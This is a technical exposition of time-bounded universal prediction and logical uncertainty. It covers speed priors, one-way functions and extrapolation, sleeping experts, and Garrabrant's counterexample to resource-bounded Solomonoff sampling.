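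2. Every interval contains a smaller one at least a quarter as wide that a short binary fraction picks out. Some input of at most log₂(1/μ(x)) bits, plus a constant, therefore makes the decoder print x.
3. The decoder needs only polynomial time, so S_Kt(x) is at least μ(x) divided by a polynomial in n.
4. The logarithm of a polynomial grows like log n. D is the expected logarithm of μ(x)/S_Kt(x), so it also grows no faster than log n, and a general theorem of Hutter's turns D into the bound on the loss.

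Mathematical statements are not random draws from μ, so the bound on expected loss does not apply to them directly, but the inequality in step 3 still applies because it holds for every record. For example, a short, fast program can compute the probability that a constant forecast of 30% assigns to any record. On every list of statements, S_Kt's logarithmic loss is therefore at most O(log n) greater than the constant forecast's.

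For S_Fast, the same steps show only that S_Fast(x) is at least μ(x)² divided by a polynomial. The extra logarithmic loss can then grow in proportion to n, so the method gives no useful bound. Filan and colleagues suspected that S_Fast has no bound like S_Kt's for sequences that involve chance, but did not settle the question, and there seems to be no published answer.

Part of the answer still follows from the weights. The sum of the squares of several positive numbers is at most the square of their sum, so S_Fast(x) is at most 2 × M(x)². Its total logarithmic loss on x is therefore at least twice M's, minus one bit. On a list that behaves like tosses of a coin with a 30% chance of "true", M loses about 0.88 bits per statement and S_Fast about 1.76, while always answering 0.5 would lose only 1 bit.

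Some of this loss comes from S_Fast's probabilities for "true" and "false" adding up to less than 1, and rescaling them would remove that part. But if S_Fast roughly squares each single forecast too, then 0.3 and 0.7 become 0.09 and 0.49, which rescale to about 16% and 84%. The more probable answer would still get the higher probability, so S_Fast might do well if judged only by the number of mistakes it makes, but its probabilities would be badly calibrated.

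### What they cost to compute

Both priors can be computed by running the phases of FAST and adding up the weights of the programs that print x. For S_Fast, the phases after phase k can add at most 2⁻ᵏ in total, so we can stop as soon as 2⁻ᵏ is small compared with the weight found so far. M has no such stopping rule. Every record of n truth values has an S_Fast probability of at least 2⁻²ⁿ divided by a polynomial, so slightly more than 2n phases are always enough. Running them takes exponential time, and a record of 30 statements may need 2⁶⁰ steps, or about 10¹⁸, ignoring polynomial factors.

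For S_Kt, the programs that the search has not yet reached are a bigger problem. There may be very many programs longer than k bits, and we know only that each needs more than k steps to read its own text. The weight missing after k phases may therefore be as large as about 2/k. There are 1,024 possible records of ten truth values, so at least one has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰ or less. Computing such a probability to within 10% takes this method at least 20,480 phases, and the number of steps has more than 6,000 digits. In general, the method takes doubly exponential time, 2^(2^(cn)) for some constant c. Counting length twice spoils S_Fast's probabilities for random sequences, but it also makes S_Fast much faster to compute.

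Both methods are faster on easy lists. If an l-bit program computes the list in f(n) steps, S_Fast gives the record a probability of at least 2⁻²ˡ/f(n), so the search can stop early. To forecast the next statement, we also need the probability of the wrong continuation. A program can print that continuation by running the l-bit program for n truth values and then adding the wrong one. This takes about 2 log₂ n extra bits, so the probability is lower by a factor of about n⁴, and the total time remains polynomial.

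Although this running time is polynomial, it is still very large. For a 20-bit program that takes n³ steps, computing S_Fast to within 10% for a record of 1,000 statements takes more than 10²⁴ steps, not counting the continuations. For a 100-bit program, it takes 2¹⁶⁰ times as many.

| | S_Kt | S_Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on deterministic polynomial-time lists | order of log n | order of log n |
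| Extra expected loss on sequences from a source estimable in polynomial time | at most of the order of √(n log n) | no useful bound known |
| Time to approximate it on any record | at most doubly exponential | at most exponential |
| Time along a polynomial-time list | at most exponential | polynomial |

Quantum computers would give only a limited speed-up. Catt and Hutter (2020), in *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, relate the speed prior to counting solutions, which is usually harder than finding one, and conclude that an exponential quantum speed-up is unlikely. Their quantum algorithm gives a quadratic speed-up, which would reduce 2⁶⁰ steps to about 2³⁰. They also give an exponentially faster algorithm, but its approximation is cruder, and the probabilities are often so small that the error may exceed the result.

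### Why polynomial time is impossible

Filan and colleagues combine the diagonal construction with the loss bounds to prove that no program can approximate either prior in polynomial time on every record. Suppose a polynomial-time program approximates S_Kt to within 10%, and a predictor always picks the answer to which the program gives the higher probability. The diagonal construction then produces a list of truth values that the predictor always gets wrong. Computing the first n values takes 2n runs of the program, so the list is computable in polynomial time and the loss bound applies to it. An error of 10% does not change the order of the bound, so the predictor should make at most about log n mistakes on those values. For large n, this contradicts the fact that it gets all n wrong.

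The argument for S_Fast is nearly the same. It does not conflict with S_Fast's polynomial running time along easy lists, because the diagonal list is not easy.

Filan and colleagues leave open how to narrow the gap between their upper and lower bounds. Keeping track of the running time in the argument gives a stronger lower bound. Suppose the approximation takes T(n) steps for a record of n statements. The list then takes about n × T(n) steps to compute, and the predictor makes at most a constant multiple of log(n × T(n)) mistakes. Since it actually makes n mistakes, T(n) must grow exponentially. For S_Fast, this matches the upper bound except for the base of the exponential. For S_Kt, a gap remains between exponential and doubly exponential time, which no later work seems to have closed.

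### Vovk's predictor with fixed limits

A predictor can run in polynomial time if it gives up some of this generality. *Prediction of Stochastic Sequences* (Vovk, 1989) considers how to estimate the probability that the next bit is 1 when a sufficiently simple source generates the sequence. As Filan and colleagues describe the method, the user chooses two limits, α and γ. A source is simple if the universal machine can compute the probability of any sequence of n bits within γ(n) steps while reading only α(n) bits of a possibly infinite program. If α grows like log n, γ is a polynomial, and both are quick to compute, then a single polynomial-time predictor succeeds on every simple source.

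The logarithmic limit on α keeps the number of candidates small. With α(n) = 2 log₂ n, there are n² possible program beginnings at stage n. If each may run for n³ steps, trying them all takes up to n⁵ steps, or 10¹⁵ for a record of 1,000 statements. The limit also delays the use of longer programs. A program that needs all of its 100 bits from the start does not fit within the limit until n reaches 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵ statements. A larger α would include it earlier but multiply the number of candidates.

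Filan and colleagues consider S_Kt more general than Vovk's predictor because it covers every source estimable in polynomial time without requiring the user to choose a polynomial first. A Vovk predictor with γ(n) = n³ has no guarantee for a source that needs n⁴ steps. This generality is an advantage for S_Kt as a theoretical standard, but a reasoner with a deadline can't use it, because they have to stop the phases of FAST at some point, which also limits program length and running time. Vovk's method makes these limits explicit, so the reasoner knows which sources the guarantee covers.

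## When fast universal prediction is possible

Vovk's predictor stays fast by considering only programs whose length grows like log n, and the FAST search doubles its work for each extra bit of program length. A better predictor would learn any list that a program of s bits generates in t steps, in time polynomial in both s and t. The diagonal argument does not rule out such a predictor, because a list built to defeat it takes longer to generate than the predictor takes to run, so t is larger and the predictor is allowed more time. Whether such a predictor exists depends on whether some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

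Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, call the task sequence extrapolation. A hidden program of at most s bits, which may use random bits, prints m blocks of n bits within t steps. The predictor is given the blocks so far and must produce the next one with nearly the same probabilities as the program. For truth values, each block is a single bit, and the predictor succeeds at a position if its probability for "true" is within ε of the right one. It may fail on a fraction δ of positions and records. Extrapolation is efficient if the predictor runs in time polynomial in m, n, s, t, 1/ε and 1/δ once m exceeds some polynomial in s, 1/ε and 1/δ.

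### Description length with a time limit

The time-bounded description length Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. (Levin's Kt sets no time limit and instead adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length.) Most strings have no short description. There are fewer than 2^9,980 programs shorter than 9,980 bits, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than one in a million 10,000-bit strings have a program that short.

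Trying every program of up to s bits takes about 2ˢ runs, and nobody knows a fast way to find Kᵗ(x) for every string x.

### One-way functions and generators

A one-way function is one that a fast program can compute but that no fast program can reverse with more than negligible probability when the input is random. Reversing it means finding any input that gives the stated output. Multiplication of two large primes is the best-known candidate. A proof that one-way functions exist would settle the P versus NP problem, so such a proof is probably very hard to find.

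A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that turns a short random seed into a longer string that no fast test can distinguish from coin flips, meaning that every fast test accepts both kinds of string with almost the same probability. Such generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. If they exist, their output can be as long as any chosen polynomial in the seed's length.

Suppose a generator G has a 1,000-bit program and stretches a 100-bit seed to 10,000 bits. Each output then has a description of about 1,100 bits, because a program can contain both G and the seed. Solomonoff's error bound therefore allows at most about 1,100 mistakes on the whole output. A fast predictor makes about 5,000 on average, the same as random guessing.

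To see why, suppose that a fast predictor guessed 51% of the bits correctly, averaged over seeds and positions. We could turn it into a test that picks a random position, runs the predictor on the bits before that position and accepts if the guess is right. The test would accept outputs of G 51% of the time and coin flips exactly 50% of the time, so G would not be a pseudorandom generator. The argument also works for logarithmic loss. Every forecaster loses at least 1 bit per coin flip on average, so we could use a fast forecaster that lost noticeably less on G's outputs to distinguish them from coin flips.

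Andrew Yao proved the converse in 1982. If a test can distinguish a generator's ℓ-bit strings from coin flips with an advantage of a, then some predictor of similar speed guesses the next bit correctly with probability at least 1/2 + a/(2ℓ). For 10,000 bits and an advantage of 0.1, this bound is only 0.500005, but even an edge that small means the generator is not secure.

An efficient extrapolator would need to do far better than this. With the seed built in, G is a deterministic program of about 1,100 bits, so the right probability for each bit is 0 or 1. One-way functions therefore rule out efficient extrapolation. Goldberg and colleagues show that one-way functions also rule out four weaker kinds of general-purpose learning. They point out that this is consistent with the practical success of machine learning, because the impossibility concerns methods guaranteed to learn everything that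 a small circuit can compute.

What makes fast universal prediction hard is the predictor's running time, not the number of rules it must compete with. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) describes a single predictor that competes, on every binary sequence, with every primitive-recursive rule. A rule is primitive recursive if the length of each of its loops is fixed before the loop starts. The class includes all polynomial-time rules and many much slower ones. But by the diagonal argument, for any given rule in the class, the predictor must sometimes run longer than that rule.

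### Coin flips in arithmetic

The statement "Bit n of generator G on seed s is 1" is decidable, short, and quick to check. If it spells out the seed, a forecaster can run G and find the answer. If the seed is hidden, the forecaster doesn't know which statement it is judging, and that is ordinary uncertainty about the value of the seed. For a case of logical uncertainty, the statement has to determine the seed without giving it in a usable form.

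Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub designed a generator that makes this possible. Let N be the product of two different primes, p and q, that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. All arithmetic here is on remainders after division by N. If y is a square and shares no prime factor with N, exactly one of its square roots is itself a square. Let r₁ be that root, let r₂ be the square root of r₁ that is itself a square, and so on. Statement k on the list is "rₖ is odd".

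With N = 77 and y = 4, the first four roots are as follows.

| k | rₖ | Check | "rₖ is odd" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9² = 81 = 77 + 4 | true |
| 2 | 25 | 25² = 625 = 8 × 77 + 9 | true |
| 3 | 16 | 16² = 256 = 3 × 77 + 25 | false |
| 4 | 4 | 4² = 16 | false |

After that the list repeats. For an N of several hundred digits, the repetition normally comes far too late to help.

The forecaster receives N, y and the earlier truth values. Anyone who also has the factors p and q can compute the roots quickly. Since N has only one factorization, p and q follow from what the forecaster already has, but it isn't given them explicitly.

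The earlier answers don't help either, because anyone who has rₖ₋₁ can recover all the roots before it by repeated squaring and work out those answers. Predicting statement k from the record is therefore no easier than predicting whether a root is odd from its square alone. Umesh and Vijay Vazirani proved that any fast program that did this noticeably better than chance would yield a fast way to factor N. If factoring is hard, a fast forecaster can do no better than 1/2, on average over random choices of N and y.

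The average over N matters because, for any single N, some program has the factors built in and answers every question correctly. That program's description is perhaps a thousand bits longer. The forecaster's hardware matters too, because a large quantum computer could factor N quickly. Some other candidate one-way functions have no known fast quantum attack.

### What follows if every function is easy to reverse

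Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin showed in 1990 that extrapolation becomes feasible, in an average sense, if one-way functions do not exist. The idea is to reconstruct a possible origin for the record and let it run on:

1. Feed the universal machine random bits r, stop it after t steps and keep only the beginning of its output. The function that takes r to this beginning is easy to compute.
2. If there are no one-way functions, a fast program can reverse this function for typical outputs. By a result of Impagliazzo and Michael Luby, it can even choose almost evenly among all the inputs that produce the record seen so far.
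3. Run the machine again on the chosen r and read off the next item.

Given the record, this draws the next item from the time-bounded universal distribution, a version of Solomonoff's prior in which every program must finish within t steps. Repeating the draw gives an estimate of the probability of "true".

Liu and Pass (2020) proved in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that one-way functions exist exactly if, for some polynomial time limit t, every fast algorithm gets the description length Kᵗ wrong on a noticeable share of random strings. One half of the proof uses a function that takes a length ℓ and an ℓ-bit program and returns ℓ and the program's output. Reversing this function on ℓ and z means finding an ℓ-bit program that prints z. If a fast algorithm can do that, it can be used to find Kᵗ(z) by trying the lengths in order and stopping at the first success.

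Step 2 above works only for typical outputs, and the record from one particular program may be very untypical. In 2023, Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima showed that the extrapolation takes time exponential in the record's computational depth. The computational depth of x is qᵗ(x) − K(x), where qᵗ(x) is −log₂ of the probability that the universal machine prints x within t steps when its input is random, and K(x) is the length of the shortest program for x with no time limit.

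A record of coin flips is shallow because extra computing time does not make a shorter description possible. The sequence of leading digits of 3↑ⁿ3, as n increases, is probably very deep. If no fast program finds a pattern in it, a fast description of which of the first 10,000 digits are 1s needs about 8,800 bits, while the slow program that computes them surely needs fewer than 1,000. Extrapolating the sequence would then take something like 2^7,800 steps.

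Goldberg and colleagues state the resulting theorem. If a fast program can reverse every easily computed function at all large input lengths, then a fast program can also learn every fast source whose program has a depth of order log n. When a fast random process picks the source, the source's program has a depth that small with high probability, however long the program is. The theorem therefore covers the lists of square roots with N and y drawn at random, but not the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3, the subject's original example. So even if cryptography were impossible, a fast forecaster might get no further than 30% on those digits.

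### From estimating description length to prediction

A stronger assumption removes the restriction to typical sources. Suppose that a fast randomized program, given any string x and any t, returns with probability at least 2/3 a number between K(x) and Kᵗ(x) + O(log |x|), where |x| is the length of x. The theorem, which Goldberg and colleagues credit to a 2026 paper by Hirahara and Nanashima, is that efficient extrapolation is then possible for every program of s bits, provided that

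m ≥ Õ(n² × s × ε⁻⁶ × δ⁻⁵),

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors.

The assumption is false if one-way functions exist. The estimator would give at most about 1,100, plus a small error, for an output of G and at least 9,980 for nearly all strings of 10,000 coin flips, so it would break the generator. The assumption would hold if every problem with quickly checkable solutions were easy on average.

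The proof is simpler when δ is a fixed constant:

1. The universal machine picks any given source of s bits with probability at least 2^(−O(s)). As with Solomonoff's prior, the total expected extra loss from using the universal distribution in place of the source is at most O(s) bits.
2. Continuing the whole record directly is too slow. Its depth can be of order s, which would make the running time exponential in s.
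3. So divide the record into b long blocks of w items each. Give the universal machine all the completed blocks as a text that it may consult, and require it to reproduce only the part of the current block seen so far.
4. Under the assumption, the depths of the blocks, each measured with the earlier blocks available, add up to at most O(s + b log t). With b of order s/log t, the average depth is of order log t, and for most blocks the sampling takes time polynomial in t.
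5. Dividing the record adds up to O(log t) bits of loss for each block, so the average loss per block is also O(log t). Spread over w items, this becomes negligible when w is of order log t/(ε² × δ). Standard inequalities then show that the forecasts are within ε of the right probabilities at all but a fraction δ of the positions.

The required length is b × w, or about s/(ε² × δ). For s = 100, ε = δ = 0.1 and a time limit of a million steps (log₂ t is about 20), the record must contain 5 blocks of 20,000 statements, or 100,000 in all, ignoring constants. Step 3 would not work with blocks of a single statement, because every statement would then incur the extra loss of about log t bits, while a forecast of 1/2 loses only one bit per statement.

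The general theorem also covers a δ that shrinks as the problem grows, but it requires far more data. Its formula gives 10¹³ statements for the same values, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Goldberg and colleagues list removing this gap as an open problem.

### Learning labels from a simulator

Producing a record can be much easier than predicting it. Goldberg and colleagues give the example of a program that chooses a random seed, prints the output of a pseudorandom generator run on that seed, and then prints the seed. The program is fast because it starts with the seed. A predictor sees the output first and would have to reverse the generator to predict the seed.

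The time-bounded universal distribution has the same asymmetry. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) draws from it by choosing a length at random, then a random program of that length, and running the program on random bits up to a time limit. Half the time it draws a uniformly random record instead, so that every possible record has some chance. Computing the probability of a given record means adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of program and random bits that could have produced it, and continuing the record means finding some of those combinations. If one-way functions exist, no fast program can do either in general.

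Voitovych and colleagues found a way to use a distribution that can only be sampled. In their setting, an unknown random process produces T items, and the learner must label each one "true" or "false" before seeing the correct label. The items may depend on one another in any way. The labeling rule must be fixed before the process starts, as mathematical truth already is. The rule must also belong to a known class with VC dimension d, the largest number of items that rules in the class can label in every possible way. The learner has a simulator that produces complete sample records from roughly the right process, but does not provide probabilities or continue a partial record. The learner also has a procedure that takes any set of labels consistent with some rule in the class and finds such a rule.

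The learner first draws sample records and lists every way the class could label their items. It extends each labeling to a rule for all items, treats these rules as forecasters, and lowers a rule's weight whenever that rule makes a mistake. With an exact simulator and T sample records, the expected number of mistakes is of order d log T, which is nearly as good as when items are drawn independently.

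If the process is unknown but fast, the universal distribution can serve as the simulator. For a process with a description of K bits, the expected number of mistakes is then at most of the order of

d log T + d × K² × 2ᴷ,

and the running time is polynomial in Tᵈ and in the time limit on the process. The second term doesn't grow with T, so the share of mistakes tends to zero. But it is about 100,000 × d for a process of 10 bits and about 10³⁴ × d for one of 100 bits. FAST pays a factor of 2ᴷ in running time, and this learner pays it in mistakes. A slower version, which takes time exponential in T, lowers the second term to about d × K.

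The true rule must also belong to the class. Otherwise, no finite number of sample records is enough, even for the class of rules "x is at least c" on the numbers from 0 to 1. A simulator that can continue a given record removes this problem, and if the simulator is exact, the regret is at most on the order of √(dT). For the universal distribution, however, continuing a record requires solving the same extrapolation problem.

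None of this lets a fast learner predict the generator's bits, because the learner predicts only the labels, not the items. If the labels are the bits of G, the class needs one rule for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ seeds, and its VC dimension may be as high as 100. The time limit Tᵈ is then too long to be useful, and the procedure that fits a rule to the labels would have to find the seed. Voitovych and colleagues prove that for some classes, any learner of this kind needs effort exponential in d, even with an exact simulator.

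## Predicting truth values as a sequence

We can treat mathematics as a single sequence of bits to predict. Garrabrant and colleagues (2015) number all the sentences in the language of ZFC as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. Bit N is 1 if ZFC proves the Nth sentence and 0 if ZFC refutes it. A program L can look for this bit by searching through all possible proofs. It stops when it finds a proof or a refutation, and it runs forever if the sentence is independent of ZFC. The forecaster receives N and must output, within a time limit that depends on N, a probability that bit N is 1.

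Such a limit can allow a great deal of computation. If sentences are numbered in order of length and the language has 100 symbols, a typical sentence of 50 symbols has a number around 10¹⁰⁰, so even a limit of N steps for the Nth sentence allows about 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Results about what happens as N grows therefore imply little about how quickly a forecaster could predict the truth value of a particular sentence.

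### Three levels of difficulty

Scott Garrabrant distinguishes three versions of the problem by when the answers arrive. A program E produces the bits. The forecaster competes with programs that may take A(n) steps on question n, and may itself take about A(n)² steps.

- At level 1, E produces bit n within A(n + 1) steps. The forecaster has to answer question n before the bit is available, but it has the bit in time for question n + 1.
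- At level 2, E produces every bit eventually, but bit n may arrive only after a million further questions.
- At level 3, E never produces some of the bits, and only the forecasts for the others count.

The forecasters in the sections on calibration and on mixtures all worked at level 1, since they learned each truth value before making the next forecast. Garrabrant concedes that this is not very realistic. If A(n + 1) were smaller than A(n)², the forecaster could compute the answer, so the time limit must more than square from each question to the next. If the limit were 1,000 steps for the first question, it would be more than 10⁹⁶ for the sixth.

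Provability belongs to level 3, with L in the role of E. Levels 2 and 3 differ in which senses of "unprovable" apply. At level 2, a missing answer always means that the computation is out of reach for now. At level 3, it may also mean that the axioms do not settle the statement, and a forecaster still waiting for L cannot tell which. Garrabrant would be happy with a solution for level 2, which he expects to bring most of the benefit, and he adds that some people see no important difference between levels 2 and 3. The gap between levels 1 and 2 is larger than it looks, because one of the most useful guarantees at level 1 is provably impossible when answers are delayed.

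### Subsequence induction

Subsequence induction almost completely solves level 1. *Subsequence Induction (draft)* describes it as a mixture of programs that may each abstain. If a program outputs no probability within the time limit, the method treats it as if it had given the mixture's probability. One program always answers immediately, so there is always at least one forecast to average.

Suppose the pool has three forecasters with equal weights. The first assigns probability 0.5 to every statement. The second forecasts only statements about first digits and assigns them probability 0.3. The third forecasts only statements that a particular number is prime and assigns them probability 0.1. The first statement is about a first digit, the second is about a prime, and both turn out to be false.

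| Forecaster | Starting weight | Forecast 1 | Weight after round 1 | Forecast 2 | Weight after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.278 | 0.5 | 0.193 |
| First digits | 0.333 | 0.3 | 0.389 | abstains | 0.389 |
| Primes | 0.333 | abstains | 0.333 | 0.1 | 0.418 |
| Mixture | | 0.40 | | 0.28 | |

In round 1 the mixture averages the two available forecasts and gives "true" a probability of 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for the correct answer, "false". The first-digit forecaster gave "false" 0.7, so its weight is multiplied by 0.7/0.6. The forecaster that always answers 0.5 has its weight multiplied by 0.5/0.6. The prime forecaster abstained, which counts as agreeing with the mixture, so its weight is multiplied by 0.6/0.6 and stays the same. The weights still add up to 1. In round 2 the first-digit forecaster abstains, and the mixture averages 0.5 and 0.1 with weights of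 0.278 and 0.333.

The guarantee follows from these factors. Each time program X makes a forecast, its weight changes by the ratio of its probability for the correct answer to the mixture's. After any number of rounds, the base-2 logarithm of the total change equals the mixture's regret against X, counted only on the statements that X forecast. No weight can exceed 1, so

regret on X's own statements ≤ log₂(1/w(X)),

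where w(X) is X's starting weight. If the starting weights come from description length, the limit is K(X) bits. In the example it is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and the actual regret is 0.22 bits against the first-digit forecaster and 0.33 bits against the prime forecaster.

Here the bound applies to every subsequence that a fast program can pick out, whereas an ordinary mixture has the same bound only for a forecaster's loss on the whole list. For any fast rule that marks some of the statements and any fast forecaster, the pool also contains a program that runs the forecaster on the marked statements and abstains on the rest, provided that the program stays within the time limit. If the rule takes 60 bits to write and the forecaster 40, the mixture loses at most about 100 bits more than the forecaster on the marked statements. This holds however rare those statements are, and however badly the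 forecaster would do on the others.

This is enough to get frequencies right. An irreducible pattern is a list that no fast program can distinguish from tosses of one biased coin. According to the draft, the forecasts converge to the correct probability on every such pattern whose probability is rational.

The rule for abstaining also removes the fault in the modified Demski prior, where silent programs came to dominate because silence carried no penalty. In subsequence induction, a program incurs the mixture's loss on every statement it skips, so staying silent gives it no advantage.

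### Sleeping experts

A reader of the draft recognized the method as a standard one in online learning, where theorists call a forecaster "asleep" when it abstains. Freund, Schapire and colleagues developed it in the 1990s in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, building on earlier work by Avrim Blum. Their motivating example was sorting news articles into categories. Each word in the vocabulary gets its own forecaster, which is awake only when the word occurs in the article. There may be about 100,000 forecasters, but only a few hundred have to do anything for a given article.

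Their algorithm averages the forecasters that are awake and updates only their weights, which gives the same numbers as in the table. Their analysis lets an adversary choose which forecasters are awake, what each one predicts and what the outcome is. The guarantee therefore needs no assumptions about the probabilities of outcomes, and neither does the bound for an ordinary mixture. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) extends the guarantee to a wider class of losses that includes the squared loss.

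Sleeping can also keep an infinite pool manageable. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* numbers its forecasters 0, 1, 2 and so on, and lets forecaster e sleep until 2ᵉ − 1 outcomes have passed. After a million outcomes, only twenty forecasters are awake. However, the mixture may make up to 2ᵉ − 1 extra mistakes before forecaster e wakes up. The same construction works for a pool of programs with a fixed time limit, so it would also suit a reasoner with a deadline.

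None of this helps when the truth values arrive late. The update in round 1 needs the truth value of statement 1, which at level 2 may not be available for a very long time. The draft reports that every attempt to extend subsequence induction beyond level 1 had failed.

### Sampling programs that match the known answers

A more direct way to copy Solomonoff's method within a time limit also seems to suit level 2, because it only uses the answers that have arrived. Garrabrant (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, describes it as follows:

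1. To forecast bit N, run E for as long as the time limit allows. This yields the first n bits, where n is much smaller than N.
2. Draw a program at random, with short programs more likely than long ones. The program may toss coins.
3. Run it on questions 1 to n, with a time limit for each question that grows with the question's number. If it gets any of them wrong, discard it and draw again.
4. Run the first program that gets all n bits right on question N, and output its answer.

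The method's probability for bit N is the chance that this procedure outputs 1. Discarding every program that gets any of the first n bits wrong has the same effect as starting with a prior over programs and updating it on those bits.

It was reasonable to expect this method to give correct frequencies. Suppose a program does well on everything except the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3, where it answers 1 with probability 50%. Adding an instruction to answer 1 with probability 30% on those questions makes the program slightly longer but more likely to match the known first digits, and this advantage grows without limit as more of them become known.

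The argument does not account for programs that link their answers to different questions. Garrabrant's counterexample uses a sequence of bits f(n) that take about 2ⁿ steps to compute. No faster program can distinguish them from tosses of a coin that gives 1 with probability 1/3. The answers to even-numbered questions are bits from this sequence, with E(2k) = f(2k). For odd-numbered questions, E(2k + 1) is 1 if exactly one of f(2k + 1) and f(10ᵏ) is 1. A sampled program may take up to n² steps on question n.

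For k = 3, the relevant questions are 7 and 1,000. Question 7 is whether exactly one of f(7) and f(1,000) is 1. A program has only 49 steps to answer it, too few to compute f(7), so the right probability is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Question 1,000 is whether f(1,000) is 1. Computing f(1,000) takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, which is also too many, so the right probability is 1/3.

By question 1,000, however, a program has a million steps. It can compute f(7) in 128 steps and look up its own guess for question 7. Only one guess for question 1,000 is consistent with both the value of f(7) and that earlier guess.

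| f(7) | Consistent guess for question 1,000 | Chance that this guess is 1 | Right probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same as the guess for question 7 | 4/9 | 1/3 |
| 1 | the opposite of the guess for question 7 | 5/9 | 1/3 |

If a program's two guesses are inconsistent, at least one is wrong, so step 3 will discard the program once both answers are known. A program that guesses the two answers independently needs two correct guesses to survive, while one that copies or reverses its earlier guess needs only one. The copying or reversing program is therefore 3 times as likely to survive if f(1,000) is 1, and 1.5 times as likely if it is 0. The same happens at every power of ten, and the factors multiply, so they eventually outweigh any extra length the copying program needs. In the limit, the method gives 4/9 or 5/9 at the powers of ten, where it should give 1/3.

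Nothing justifies the change from 1/3. The guess for question 7 was a coin toss made without knowing f(7) or f(1,000), so it carries no information about f(1,000). On the powers of ten, the method's average logarithmic loss is about 0.99 bits per question, compared with 0.92 for a constant forecast of 1/3 and 1 for a constant forecast of 1/2. The method therefore misses nearly all of the improvement that forecasting 1/3 gives over forecasting 1/2.

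This could not happen at level 1, because the forecaster would have the true answer to question 7 long before question 1,000 and would not need its old guess. In the counterexample, the answer to question 7 depends on f(1,000), so the forecaster gets it only after about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

Garrabrant's first version of the counterexample linked pairs of statements about first digits with "if and only if". Abram Demski found a gap in it, since a program could choose its guesses on the linked statements so that its later answers still had the right probabilities. Garrabrant and Demski then agreed on a version with a more restricted list of questions, though neither wrote out a formal proof. Demski also observed that the selection favors programs that store definite answers in their own text over programs that toss coins, because a stored answer can be reused in later questions. A heavier penalty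 on each bit of program text removes this advantage only if it also stops the method from learning.

Garrabrant suspects that the failure affects every method that scores programs by their number of correct answers and samples them by score and length. He tried two repairs. *Fixing Resource Bounded Solomonoff Induction (draft)* tests the sampled programs only on a set of questions so sparse that a program always has time to compute the true answers to all the earlier ones in the set. The set has to be partly random, since otherwise a program could recognize the untested questions and answer them badly. The post includes a proof, along with a note that one step is wrong.

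*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty: Iterated Resource Bounded Solomonoff Induction* describes the other repair, which makes a new record of guesses for questions 1 to n each time it forecasts bit n. Every guess in the record gets about the same computing time, so none has to agree with a guess that an earlier run made in less time. Garrabrant had no positive results about this method. The minimax method in the 2015 paper avoids the failure by choosing a probability directly instead of sampling programs that match the whole record.

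### Updating the universal prior on theorems

In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, cousin_it (2018) suggested applying Solomonoff's prior to level 3 directly, which would have made most of this machinery unnecessary. The prior gives a probability to every infinite sequence of bits, so we can update it on a fact like "the seventh bit is 1" without specifying the first six. In the proposal, bit N stands for sentence number N of Peano arithmetic, and a program searches through all proofs in order of length. Whenever the search proves or refutes a sentence, we update the prior on that bit, which also changes the probabilities of all the other sentences.

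Every theorem gets probability 1 by the time the search reaches its proof. The hope was that the prior would predict theorems long before then. If it picks up every computable regularity, it should learn, for example, that B is provable whenever A and "A implies B" are. cousin_it did not want to assign stable probabilities to the independent statements, and called many of them "basically hallucinations".

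The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy asked which theorem supported the claim about regularities. The closest one she knew was in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011), which covers sequences in which only some bits follow a rule. For instance, each even-numbered bit might repeat the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. If the arbitrary bits are uncomputable, no program generates the whole sequence, so Solomonoff's original theorem does not apply. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the prior's forecasts for the bits that follow the rule still converge to the correct values if we rescale the probabilities for 0 and 1 to add up to 1. Without rescaling, convergence can fail even for repeated bits.

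Kosoy pointed out that this theorem covers only the later bit of each pair, after the forecaster has seen everything before it. Nobody had proved that the prior gives the same probability now to two future bits that are certain to be equal, and the proposal required this kind of relation between unsettled statements. The theorem also didn't cover rules that involve chance, such as "30% of these statements are true", and it gave no rate of convergence.

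The author accepted the objection, marked the post as retracted, and added a small example of how a mixture can miss a true pattern. In the example, a prior puts weight 1/2 on each of two hypotheses. Under the first, all even-numbered bits are 0 and the odd-numbered ones are random. The second reverses this. If the actual sequence is all 0s, each odd-numbered bit moves the weights to 1/3 and 2/3, and each even-numbered bit moves them back to 1/2 and 1/2. The forecast probability that the next even-numbered bit is 0 therefore stays at 2/3 forever, although every such bit has been 0. A specialist that forecasts only the even-numbered bits would have corrected this quickly. The universal prior predicts this particular sequence well because it also includes the program that prints only 0s.

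Garrabrant replied that if Solomonoff's prior does learn such patterns, it is because its pool of hypotheses is rich enough, not because of how it combines them. Suppose that every even-numbered bit is 1, the odd-numbered bits are uncomputable, and the pool also contains one uncomputable hypothesis that predicts every odd-numbered bit correctly. On each odd-numbered bit, this hypothesis gains about one bit of weight over rivals that can only guess. From time to time it can give the next even-numbered bit a 90% chance of being 0. It then loses 3.3 bits of weight but recovers them over the next four odd-numbered bits, so the mixture keeps making serious errors on a trivial pattern. With sleeping experts, the bound for a specialist in even-numbered bits holds whatever else is in the pool. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) instead enlarges the pool. It proves results on calibration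 and on selected bits for a class of hypotheses that may depend on the predictor's own forecasts.

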